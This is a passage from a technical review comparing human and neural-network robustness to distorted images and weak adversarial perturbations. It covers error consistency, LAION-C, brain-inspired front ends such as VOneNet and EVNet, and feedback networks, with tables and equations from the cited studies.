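| ResNet-50 | convolutional | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | convolutional | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| ViT-S | transformer | about 1 million | 57.9% | 0.216 |
| ViT-L | transformer | about 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | transformer | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | convolutional | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

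Noisy Student, which learned partly from labels that another network had generated, beat people by a large margin on average. The ViT-L trained on 14 million images also beat them. A ResNet-50 gained almost 12 points from training on 940 million images, with no change to its architecture. People remained more robust on the tests with sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflicts and blur. In all of these except blur, texture is missing or misleading.

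Two techniques that need fewer resources gave mixed results. SimCLR, which trains networks without labels, did unusually well on noise, low contrast and images reduced to fine detail. But networks trained in the ordinary way with SimCLR's data augmentation did just as well, so the benefit came from the augmentation. Adversarial training made networks worse at ordinary distortions, lowering average accuracy from 54.5% with no adversarial training to 50.1% with the heaviest. A brain-inspired model that resists adversarial attacks could have the same weakness, and testing it only on attacks would not reveal this.

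### Similar scores, different mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different images. Error consistency corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each classifies 95% of images correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the images. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A κ of 0 means the observers agree no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

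Noisy Student had the highest accuracy of the 52 models but a lower error consistency with people than a plain ResNet-50. CLIP had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.281, but this was still well below the consistency between one person and another. More accurate models also made more human-like mistakes on the five test sets where people were more accurate than the models, but not on the other twelve.

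If a network can match people on distorted images while making quite different mistakes, it probably recognizes the images in a different way, and copying the brain is then only one way to become robust. Geirhos and colleagues found that models agreed with each other far more than with people, even across different architectures. They suspect that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts. Results on all five image sets without graded distortions support this. A ResNet-50's errors matched those of VGG-16, a different architecture trained on the same photographs, better than those of another ResNet-50 trained on images with painted textures. On sketches, agreement was 0.74 with VGG-16 and 0.44 with the other ResNet-50.

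### Data or architecture?

The large transformers did well in 2021, but they differed from the convolutional networks in size and training recipe as well as architecture. Geirhos and colleagues tried to separate these factors with a regression over all 52 models. A large training set strongly predicted accuracy on altered images (p = 0.000000005). Being a transformer had no significant overall effect (p = 0.86), although the benefit of extra data depended on the architecture (p = 0.017). These are correlations among models that other people had built for other purposes, so they are a poor substitute for comparing models trained the same way.

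Evidence from natural distribution shifts supports the same conclusion. Taori and colleagues found that new architectures had higher clean accuracy but added little effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only technique that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. On ImageNetV2, a new test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images gained none.

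CLIP did far better than these models, losing about 6 points when tested on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible explanations: the number of training images, the mix of images, the captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, the training rule that pulls matching images and captions together.

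To test whether training on captions makes models more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 to match the photographs with their text and another to classify them. Both models showed about the same relation between clean accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, so the captions added no effective robustness.

They then tried the reverse, keeping varied images and discarding nearly all the language. They trained a transformer with SimCLR on about 15 million Flickr images, then taught it categories using labels found by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

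The evidence didn't support the other explanations either. Changing the prompts raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as did mixing in random guesses. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had already found that cutting the number of images in ImageNet to as little as a thirty-second lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. The remaining explanation is the mix of images. Captions help indirectly, because they let engineers use varied pictures from the web without paying anyone to label them.

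The experimental models were much weaker than OpenAI's, however, so this explanation is not certain.

 

Geirhos and colleagues also found that CLIP training with a ResNet-50 image network gave surprisingly poor results on distorted images, and concluded that architecture and loss interact. This is compatible with the finding on effective robustness to natural shifts, because it concerns raw accuracy, mostly on synthetic distortions. Still, the evidence that data matters more than architecture is stronger for natural shifts than for noise and blur.

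CLIP learned from images on the web, which is full of sketches, cartoons and blurred photographs, so these may not be unfamiliar to it. *Comparative Vision Science*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises two studies of how training images affect robustness. In the first, CLIP's accuracy on supposedly unfamiliar images was largely independent of how closely they resembled its training images, so it wasn't just retrieving near-copies. In the second, researchers controlled which kinds of image transformers learned from, such as natural photographs or sketches. Robustness stayed limited without enough images of the relevant kind, even when the training set was large. Together, the studies suggest that CLIP can recognise sketches unlike any in its training set, but only if it has trained on other sketches.

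These results provide a second baseline, alongside the ImageNet network trained with strong augmentation. To be the better choice for an engineer, a brain-inspired network also has to compete with a standard network trained on hundreds of millions of varied images, or improve such a network when combined with it.

### Harder distortions in 2025

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed a test for models trained on web images. They searched LAION, a huge public collection of such images, and easily found pictures resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so they invented six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. They applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs from 16 categories.

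The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The table also shows the accuracy of one large CLIP-pretrained transformer before and after further training on the distortions.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Before | After | Best person against best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% | similar |
| Vertical lines | bent line segments replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% | similar, but people lead at the greatest strength |
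| Glitched | strips and colour channels shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% | similar |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightness changes from square to square | 88.2% | 97.8% | model well ahead |
| Geometric shapes | overlapping shapes cover parts of it | 64.4% | 89.8% | model well ahead |
| Stickers | patches of other images cover parts of it | 24.6% | 67.4% | model well ahead |

The same transformer scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs, so the distortions lowered its accuracy considerably. The large gains after further training show that the distorted images still contained enough information for a network to recognise most of the objects.

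People had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, compared with 200 ms in the earlier experiments. This weakens the objection that networks caught up only because people saw the images too briefly. Many of the networks still had an advantage, because they had trained on ImageNet and the photographs came from its validation set. They had learned from pictures in the same style and could exploit typical backgrounds. Li and colleagues think the models probably did use background pixels. Error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models.

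Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset of the images and found the distortions difficult for both. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

The choice of test images can create a gap between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. Between the last recognisable version and the next, more cropped or blurred one, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machine vision. This seemed to show that people rely on precise features that the algorithms ignored. But when other researchers used a network to select the images, the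 fall was moderately large for the network and small for people. Some of the original difference may therefore have come from choosing images at the point where people fail.

### When only motion is left

Most of these tests use still photographs, but people normally see a moving world. An animal whose coat matches the background can be invisible until it moves. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* describes a laboratory version in which an abstract 3D shape and its background had the same kind of high-contrast texture, which hid the shape until it rotated. People who watched these 400 ms videos were close to perfect at matching shapes across different textures.

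People can also recognise actions from motion when the usual appearance of the scene is removed. In *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026), 22 people watched ordinary videos and two kinds of video altered in this way. They recognised the actions in the altered videos well without any training on them, though less accurately than in the ordinary ones. Half the participants saw one kind of altered video first and half saw the other, to control for learning during the experiment.

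*Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compared networks with neurons in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The experimenters trained decoders, simple programs that read information from neural activity, to extract an object's motion from responses to natural videos. The decoders still recovered direction and speed from IT when the videos kept the object's path but removed its texture and shape. Decoders trained the same way on video networks worked on natural videos but failed when only motion remained.

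This is the best current support for the premise, because the manipulation that made the networks fail left the signal in IT intact. But it concerns motion and provides little evidence about recognising a noisy photograph. It also suggests copying a different feature of the brain from those used in most brain-inspired image models, which process one still picture at a time.

### Small perturbations also affect people and neurons

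Human vision seems to surpass standard networks most clearly in resisting adversarial perturbations, but people are not completely immune. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled several networks at once and showed the altered images to people for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations shifted people's choices towards the attack's target category. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues found a smaller effect without a time limit. For example, when people were asked which of two altered images looked more like a cat, they picked the one perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance.

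Adversarial perturbations affect people much less than they affect networks, but the attacks on people are also weaker. An attacker can calculate a network's gradient exactly but can only guess at a person's. The human experiments used perturbations designed for networks and relied on some of the effect transferring to people, so they can't show how well people would withstand an attack designed for the human visual system.

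Guo and colleagues came closer to a direct attack in 2022 by designing perturbations to change the responses of individual neurons in the macaque visual system. The neurons were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks. If that holds generally, copying the responses of single neurons would protect a network no more than adversarial training does. The animal's behaviour could still be more robust than its individual neurons, because the brain combines signals from many of them. A perturbation that changes one neuron's response may have little effect on the rest.

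## Networks with a built-in model of the retina and V1

Neuroscientists know the first stages of vision well enough to describe them with equations. Several groups have used those equations to replace the first layer of a convolutional network with a fixed model of early vision, and trained the remaining layers as usual. One such network, VOneNet, models V1. Another, EVNet, adds a model of the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay in the thalamus. Both withstand weak adversarial attacks far better than an ordinary network of the same type. Their gains on corrupted images and changes of style are much smaller, and both lose some accuracy on clean images.

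### A fixed model of V1

Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020). Its front end, the VOneBlock, applies striped Gabor filters:

g(x, y) = exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are positions across and along the stripes, σ₁ and σ₂ set the size of the patch, f is the number of stripe cycles per degree of the visual field, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. The designers drew the angles, sizes and stripe frequencies at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkey V1, and kept the filters fixed during training.

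Half of the block's 512 channels imitate simple cells and set negative responses to zero. Each of the others imitates a complex cell by combining the responses, a and b, of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. Its output is proportional to √(a² + b²). If an edge moves slightly, a may fall while b rises, so the output changes little.

The block then adds random noise to every response, during testing as well as training. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, give the rule as

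noisy response = z + N(0, |az + b|) / a

where z is the response without noise and N(0, v) is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v. The constants a = 0.35 and b = 0.07 scale the responses to match the number of spikes that V1 neurons fire in 25 ms. The variance grows with the response, as it does in cortical neurons. A response of 1 receives noise with a standard deviation of about 1.9, and a response of 10 receives about 5.4, so strong responses are relatively more reliable. Even a silent unit receives noise of about 0.76.

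Finally, a trainable layer compresses the 512 channels to 64 and feeds them into a ResNet-50 that has lost its own first layer.

### What the noise does

Dapello, Feather and colleagues investigated why VOneNet is harder to attack in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021). They treated a layer's response to an image as a point in a space with one axis for each unit, so that slightly perturbed copies of the image form a cloud of points. From layer to layer, this cloud stayed about the same width in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but grew wider in both VOneNet and an ordinary ResNet-50. However, VOneNet's noise also spread its responses to the clean image into a cloud, and the two clouds overlapped when the perturbation was small. During training, the later layers learn to give the same answer across the clean cloud, so a perturbation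 that keeps the response inside that cloud has little effect.

If this explanation is right, the protection should disappear once a perturbation is large compared with the noise, and on ImageNet it did. With an ℓ∞ limit of 1/1020, VOneNet's accuracy was 62.6% and a plain ResNet-50's was 23.4%. At 1/255, their accuracies were 30.4% and 0.4%. At 4/255, VOneNet's accuracy fell to 1.2%.

Dapello and colleagues also built a speech-recognition network with noise added after a simulated inner ear. Training with noise made this network more robust even when they switched the noise off for the test, so some of the protection does not depend on confusing the attacker. Leaving the noise on during the test helped further.

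Su and Kempe tested the V1 front end on CIFAR-10 against attacks with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which they say is 16 times the strength used in the original VOneNet work. They attached several front ends to a small convolutional network and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD, averaging ten gradients per step.

| Front end | Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 block | Poisson-like | 58.7% | 9.5% |
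| V1 block | none | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Random fixed filters | Poisson-like | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| Wavelets | fixed size, 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelets | fixed size, 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Ordinary layer, with adversarial training | none | 58.1% | 31.5% |

Neither the V1 filters nor the noise achieved much alone. Together they gave some robustness, but adversarial training gave over three times as much at almost the same clean accuracy. PGD reduced the V1 block's accuracy to 9.5%, while AutoAttack reduced it only to 27.6%, so AutoAttack was the weaker attack on this network. The AutoAttack result is therefore not good evidence that the V1 block is as robust as adversarial training, which scored 26.2% under the same attack.

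Su and Kempe used a standard wavelet transform, with no measurements from monkeys, and at similar clean accuracy it was about twice as robust as the V1 block. This is evidence against the claim that copying V1's biological details is what improves robustness. Filters of this general kind may still be useful, because wavelets are also small striped patches at several angles and scales, much like Gabor filters.

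The two studies got different results on whether the noise has to be Poisson-like. Dapello and colleagues found that VOneNet did about as well on ImageNet with fixed-size noise as with Poisson-like noise. In Su and Kempe's tests, fixed-size noise left the V1 block with almost no accuracy under PGD. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Su and Kempe's fixed noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.35, less than half of what the Poisson-like rule gives a silent unit. Dapello and colleagues scaled theirs to the average level in the block. The two studies also used attacks of different strengths.

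### Adding the retina and the thalamus

*Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) introduces EVNet (Early Vision Network), which adds another fixed block in front of VOneNet's. The new block imitates two kinds of LGN cell, with three channels for P cells and one for M cells. P cells have small receptive fields and compare colours, such as red with green, while M cells have larger receptive fields and respond only to light and dark.

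Its first step is light adaptation:

x_LA = (x − x̄) / x̄

where x is a pixel value and x̄ is the average over the whole image. Take a pixel of 0.6 in an image that averages 0.4. The result is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Halving all the light gives 0.3 and 0.2, and the result is still 0.5. Adding a uniform haze of 0.2 gives 0.8 and 0.6, and the result drops to 0.33, so this step corrects for dim light but not for haze.

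The second step is a difference-of-Gaussians filter, which subtracts a broad bump from a narrow one:

w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − k · exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²)

The centre radius r_c is smaller than the surround radius r_s, and k is the relative strength of the surround. A small bright spot excites the centre. Light that also covers the surround cancels part of that response, so the filter responds more strongly to spots and edges than to evenly lit areas.

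The third step, contrast normalisation, divides each response by a measure of the activity around it:

x_CN = x_DoG / (c₅₀ + √(x²_DoG ∗ w_CN))ⁿ

Here x_DoG is the filter's response, and the square root is a local average weighted by a bell-shaped window, w_CN. The constants c₅₀ and n control how strongly the response levels off. With illustrative values of c₅₀ = 0.2 and n = 1, a response of 0.2 among neighbours of equal strength becomes 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A response of 0.8, also among equal neighbours, becomes 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. A fourfold increase in contrast therefore raises the output by only 60%.

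The block then adds its own noise, so Piper and colleagues reduced the noise in the V1 block to keep the variance of the final output equal to its mean. They chose the other constants with an automatic search over 640 settings, comparing the model with six measured properties of LGN cells. The model's P cells closely match those of monkeys in centre radius (0.041° against 0.042°), but not in the radius over which light inhibits them (0.226° against 0.564°).

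### Where EVNet's gains come from

Piper and colleagues trained three copies of each network on ImageNet and averaged the results. Their combined score is the mean of three accuracies: under 12 PGD attacks, on ImageNet-C, and on five sets of images in other styles. The table also includes networks trained with PRIME, a data augmentation method that alters training images with random transformations drawn from deliberately broad distributions.

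| Network | Combined score | Adversarial | Corruptions | Other styles | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.8% | 8.3% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 75.4% |
| VOneNet | 34.5% | 26.1% | 40.4% | 37.1% | 72.9% |
| EVNet | 36.1% | 28.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 34.4% | 31.3% | 32.5% | 39.5% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 36.5% | 14.3% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 76.0% |
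| VOneNet with PRIME | 42.1% | 28.7% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 74.0% |
| EVNet with PRIME | 42.7% | 30.7% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 72.0% |

EVNet's combined score is 9.3 points higher than the ResNet-50's. It gains 20.0 points under adversarial attack, 2.8 on corruptions and 4.8 on other styles. Of these gains combined, 72% comes from adversarial robustness and only about a tenth from corruptions.

The adversarial figure depends on which attacks are averaged. Piper and colleagues used four attack strengths for each of three norms. Over the two weaker strengths, accuracy rises from 16.4% for the ResNet-50 to 53.8% for EVNet. Over the two stronger ones, it rises from about 0.2% to 2.7%. If the benchmark had used only the stronger attacks, EVNet's combined gain would have been about 3.4 points. On the full adversarial average, EVNet comes close to the adversarially trained network while keeping eight points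 more clean accuracy, which is an advantage if the expected attacks are weak.

The small average gain on corruptions hides a large gain and a large loss:

| Network | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.2% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 49.5% |
| VOneNet | 35.9% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 52.2% |
| EVNet | 39.6% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 53.5% |

EVNet is 10.4 points better on noise and 5.5 points worse on weather. Performance on weather also fell when Piper and colleagues attached the front end to two other convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and CORnet-Z. Clean accuracy fell by 6.7 points in EfficientNet-B0 and 8.5 points in CORnet-Z, more than in the ResNet-50.

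An earlier version of the model did not have this weakness. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 categories, and left out the noise. It compared a ResNet-18 with VOneNet, EVNet and RetinaNet, which has the retina and LGN stage but no V1. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy was about 22.0% for the ResNet-18, 24.3% for VOneNet, 24.7% for RetinaNet and 26.0% for EVNet. EVNet raised accuracy on snow from 23.7% to 30.1%, and also improved it on frost and fog.

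The 2025 version has different noise and larger images, and its light adaptation now uses the average of the whole image instead of a local average. Light adaptation is unlikely to be the main cause of the weather loss, because VOneNet has none and shows the same reversal between the two studies. The noise and the change of dataset are more likely causes.

More than half of the gain on other styles comes from ImageNet-Drawing, where accuracy rises from 20.9% to 33.9%. A program made those images by turning ImageNet photographs into coloured-pencil drawings. Accuracy rises by 5.9 points on ImageNet-Cartoon, which a program also made from photographs, and by 2.7 points on the paintings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-Sketch it falls slightly, from 23.3% to 22.7%. EVNet seems to handle familiar photographs with a filter applied better than pictures that someone drew.

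### Against and alongside PRIME

The plain ResNet-50 with PRIME and EVNet without PRIME have almost the same combined score, 36.5% and 36.1%, but different strengths. The ResNet-50 with PRIME leads by 10.7 points on corruptions, 4.7 on other styles and 5.6 on clean images, while EVNet leads by 14.0 points under attack. An engineer worried about snow or blur would choose PRIME, so premise 4, that simpler methods do not give the same gain, fails for corruptions.

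Part of PRIME's lead may come from longer training. Piper and colleagues trained all the networks in the ordinary way for 50 passes through ImageNet, then trained the PRIME networks for another 50 with PRIME. The three PRIME networks all had the same number of passes, so comparisons among them don't have this problem.

Among those three, EVNet scores 6.2 points higher than the ResNet-50. It gains 16.4 points under attack, 0.6 on corruptions and 1.4 on other styles, so almost nine tenths of the improvement is in resisting attacks. The retina and LGN stage contributes little of this. EVNet with PRIME scores 2.0 points higher than VOneNet with PRIME under attack, but 0.1 or 0.2 lower on the other two tests and 2.0 lower on clean images. The weaker version of premise 4, that a copied feature still helps a network trained on varied data, therefore holds for weak attacks but barely for the rest.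 The comparison lacks a ResNet-50 trained with both PRIME and adversarial examples, the natural alternative for someone who wants both kinds of robustness.

### Could the attacks have failed?

Noise can cause gradient masking, which makes a network seem more robust to adversarial attacks than it is. Piper and colleagues therefore let the gradient pass through the noise and averaged it over ten draws at each of the attack's 64 steps. On 500 images, raising the number of draws from ten to 64 lowered accuracy only marginally, and steps beyond about 32 didn't strengthen the attack. Accuracy also fell steadily to zero as the perturbations grew, as it should when an attack works.

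These checks make it unlikely that the whole gain is an illusion, but they are limited because every attack was a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Piper and colleagues did not report results for AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack. Su and Kempe's experience suggests that AutoAttack might not have been stronger, but a gradient-free attack would have been an independent test.

The same question applies to a different retina model. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a fixed filter based on gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neighbouring photoreceptors. The filter significantly improved the accuracy of several popular networks under various adversarial attacks when placed in front of them. No error signal passes back through the filter during training, but an attacker could still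 calculate a gradient through it. The evidence for robustness is therefore only as strong as the attacks that calculated this gradient.

### Which parts do the work

Premise 2 is that an identifiable feature of the visual system is responsible for its robustness. Removing parts of a network can show which of the copied features matter for the model's robustness, but not what protects a monkey's vision. Piper and colleagues removed six parts of EVNet in turn and trained two copies of each reduced network. The adversarial column here covers only the weaker attacks, so it can't be compared with the one in the main results.

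| Network | Adversarial (weaker attacks) | Corruptions | Other styles | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EVNet | 53.8% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 70.5% |
| Without the V1 block | 51.8% | 42.7% | 38.2% | 71.6% |
| Without noise in the retina and LGN stage | 48.5% | 41.9% | 37.4% | 72.6% |
| Without P cells | 46.7% | 34.9% | 33.6% | 60.7% |
| Without M cells | 54.0% | 42.2% | 38.2% | 70.3% |
| Without contrast normalisation | 53.5% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 70.7% |
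| Without light adaptation | 55.1% | 40.4% | 37.4% | 69.8% |

Without the V1 block, the network loses two points under attack and gains slightly on everything else. VOneNet's filters, taken from decades of recordings, are close to redundant once the network has the four retina and LGN channels.

Removing the noise from the early stage matters more, lowering accuracy under attack by 5.3 points, to below VOneNet's 50.5%. The adversarial benefit of the retina and LGN stage therefore comes mainly from its noise, and its filters add nothing visible. This network still had noise, because Piper and colleagues increased the noise in the V1 block to keep the total the same. The experiment therefore shows that noise works better when some of it enters early, but not how EVNet would perform without noise.

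Removing the P cells hurts performance most, but it also removes all colour and leaves a single channel. Clean accuracy falls by almost ten points, so most of the harm may come from the missing information. The network without P cells had by far the highest shape bias, 77.8%, compared with 48.9% for the full EVNet and 18.8% for the ResNet-50. But it had the lowest accuracy on corrupted images of any network in the experiment, so a preference for shape evidently doesn't guarantee robustness.

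Similarly, removing either M cells or contrast normalisation made the network's responses markedly less like those of real V1 neurons but left its robustness almost unchanged.

### Does the front end have to match V1?

The redundancy of the V1 block is hard to reconcile with an earlier result from some of the same researchers. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) compared two noise-free VOneNets that differed only in how their Gabor filters were chosen. One network's filter properties were drawn from measurements of monkey V1, while the other's were drawn uniformly and independently from the same ranges. The researchers trained four copies of each network on Tiny ImageNet, along with four ordinary ResNet-18s.

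The biological version was more accurate than the uniform one on all 15 corruptions. Its average accuracy across them was about 23.9%, compared with 21.8% for the uniform version and 22.1% for the ResNet-18, so V1-like filters with the wrong mix of properties gave no benefit. The biological version was also more accurate than the uniform one on clean images (56.6% compared with 55.7%).

Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to how the filters' properties are combined. In real V1, the size of a cell's receptive field is related to the width of the stripes it prefers. Independent sampling ignores this relation and produces many filters that combine very fine stripes with very small receptive fields. The biological version has almost none of these filters, which respond strongly and dominate the input to later layers. The researchers also considered whether the biological filters might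 remove fine detail, and with it the noise, but both versions had similar numbers of filters for fine stripes.

This comparison is well controlled, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. It shows that a network's bank of Gabor filters works better with V1's mix of properties than with a uniform mix. It doesn't show that V1's mix is necessary for robustness, since RetinaNet, which has no V1 filters, had a slightly higher average on the same 15 corruptions. The experiment also didn't include a third mix that kept receptive-field size tied to stripe width but was otherwise unlike V1. Wavelets have that relation because they are all scaled copies of one pattern, and they did well in Su and Kempe's adversarial tests. The benefit may therefore come from this relation, which V1 shares with other filter banks.

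In *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* (2022), Evans, Malhotra and Bowers had already reported a benefit from filters modelled on early vision. Piper and colleagues cite it as one of several studies in which such filters improved robustness.

### Normalisation on its own

Contrast normalisation belongs to a wider family of operations called divisive normalisation, in which the activity of other neurons divides a neuron's response. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, built a version called tuned normalisation into the early layers of a ResNet-50:

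x′_c = x_c / (1 + Σ p_k x_k)

Here x_c is the response of channel c at one position, and the sum is over all channels at that position. The weights p_k follow a bell curve centred on the channel half the list away from c, so that channel suppresses c the most. Training sets the width of the curve.

Tuned normalisation was the only one of five added components that improved average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures, raising it by 0.5 points from the plain network's 27.8%. The largest gains, about one point, were on brightness, defocus blur, stretching and pixelation. The other four components were difference-of-Gaussians filters, filters that vary with position, an enlarged centre of the visual field, and an existing form of divisive normalisation. Cirincione and colleagues had earlier reported that this form of divisive normalisation made networks more robust, so its benefit seems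 to depend on the network or the training.

The failure of the difference-of-Gaussians filters also conflicts with the RetinaNet result. Pogoncheff and colleagues applied trainable filters to a quarter of the larger convolutions in the network's early layers, whereas RetinaNet has fixed filters at the very front, together with light adaptation. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

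### Deeper layers and transformers

A fixed front end does not directly constrain the layers after it. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) examines how straight a path a network's responses follow as a video plays. Straighter paths may make it easier to predict what comes next. In a network with VOneNet's front end followed by a version of CORnet, the path became more curved again after the V1 stage. Adversarial training, which has no obvious counterpart in biology, produced straighter paths than the biological mechanisms did.

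Researchers have so far tested these front ends only with convolutional networks of modest size. EVNet's three back ends were all convolutional, and the largest was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A comparison with standard models trained on far larger datasets would be a much harder test of premise 4.

One idea from V1 has reached transformers in a different form. Some V1 cells combine excitation by a preferred pattern with inhibition by its opposite, an arrangement called push-pull inhibition. van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, adapted it to the weights with which each patch of an image draws on the others. Ordinary attention gives every patch a positive weight, A⁺, even if it matches poorly. The new version also calculates A⁻, which is largest for the worst matches, and subtracts it:

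A = max(A⁺ − αA⁻, ε)

where α is a strength learned in training and ε is a tiny positive number. The network then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose three patches have raw match scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their ordinary weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With α at 1, subtraction leaves practically all the weight on the first patch.

Over three training runs, a small transformer with this change scored 40.4% on ImageNet-R, compared with 39.4% without it, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 79%. A second transformer gained 0.7 points. The change also reduced relative corruption error on ImageNet-C and adds almost no computation. The link to biology is loose, because push-pull inhibition in V1 acts within a cell's receptive field and this version acts between distant patches. Both transformers were small and trained only on ImageNet, and van der Wal and colleagues leave larger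 models to future work.

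## Networks with feedback connections and internal noise

VOneNet and EVNet imitate the first stages of vision, but their later layers still pass signals in only one direction. In the visual cortex, many connections form loops, which may let the brain use a first impression of an image to refine its early processing. Networks with similar loops often classify noisy images more accurately than one-way networks, but some of that gain may come from extra computation. In one carefully matched experiment, feedback helped against random noise only in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units.

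### Lateral, top-down and predictive loops

With lateral recurrence, a layer's activity at one time step becomes part of its own input at the next. The network processes the same image for several steps. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, use this update for layer ℓ at step t:

h(ℓ, t) = tanh( W ∗ h(ℓ − 1, t) + U ∗ h(ℓ, t − 1) )

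Here ∗ means convolution, which slides filters over a map. The network applies the filters W to the layer below (or to the image, for the first layer) and the filters U to the layer's own previous activity. The tanh function maps the total to a value between −1 and 1.

Top-down feedback carries signals from a later layer to an earlier one. In the same networks it runs from the third layer to the first:

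h(1, t) = tanh( V ∗ [b(t), u(t)] )

where b(t) is the activity the first layer would have had without feedback, u(t) is the third layer's activity from the previous step, enlarged to fit, and V is a further set of filters that combines them. Training determines what the feedback does.

Driving feedback can activate a unit by itself, while modulatory feedback only strengthens or weakens the unit's responses to other input. In the published reviews of *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, which tested networks on sights and sounds together, a reviewer points out that modulatory feedback alone could impair performance on visual tasks.

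Predictive coding is a theory about what top-down signals contain. Each stage predicts the activity of the stage below, and the error in the prediction is used to correct the stage that made it. Khan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain*, give one step as

eₙ(t + 1) = Fₙ( β eₙ₋₁(t + 1) ) + λ pₙ(t) + γ eₙ(t) − α ∇εₙ(t)

Here eₙ is the activity of stage n, Fₙ is its ordinary forward computation, and pₙ is the prediction of eₙ from the stage above. The error εₙ is the mean squared difference between the activity of the stage below and stage n's prediction of it. The last term changes eₙ in the direction that reduces this error. The constants β, λ and γ add up to 1. In one stage they were 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75, so most of the old activity carried over to the next step. The network's weights stay fixed while its activity changes.

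### Why a second pass might help

Suppose noise wipes out the middle of a vertical edge. The unit there receives no input from the image, but the units above and below it both have an activity of 0.8. If lateral connections with a weight of 0.5 link each of them to the middle unit, its activity at the next step is tanh(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.66, which restores most of the edge. Top-down feedback can use information from more of the image. If later layers respond to ears and a muzzle, their feedback can strengthen early responses that fit the outline of a dog and weaken responses to stray speckles, but it can also reinforce a wrong first guess.

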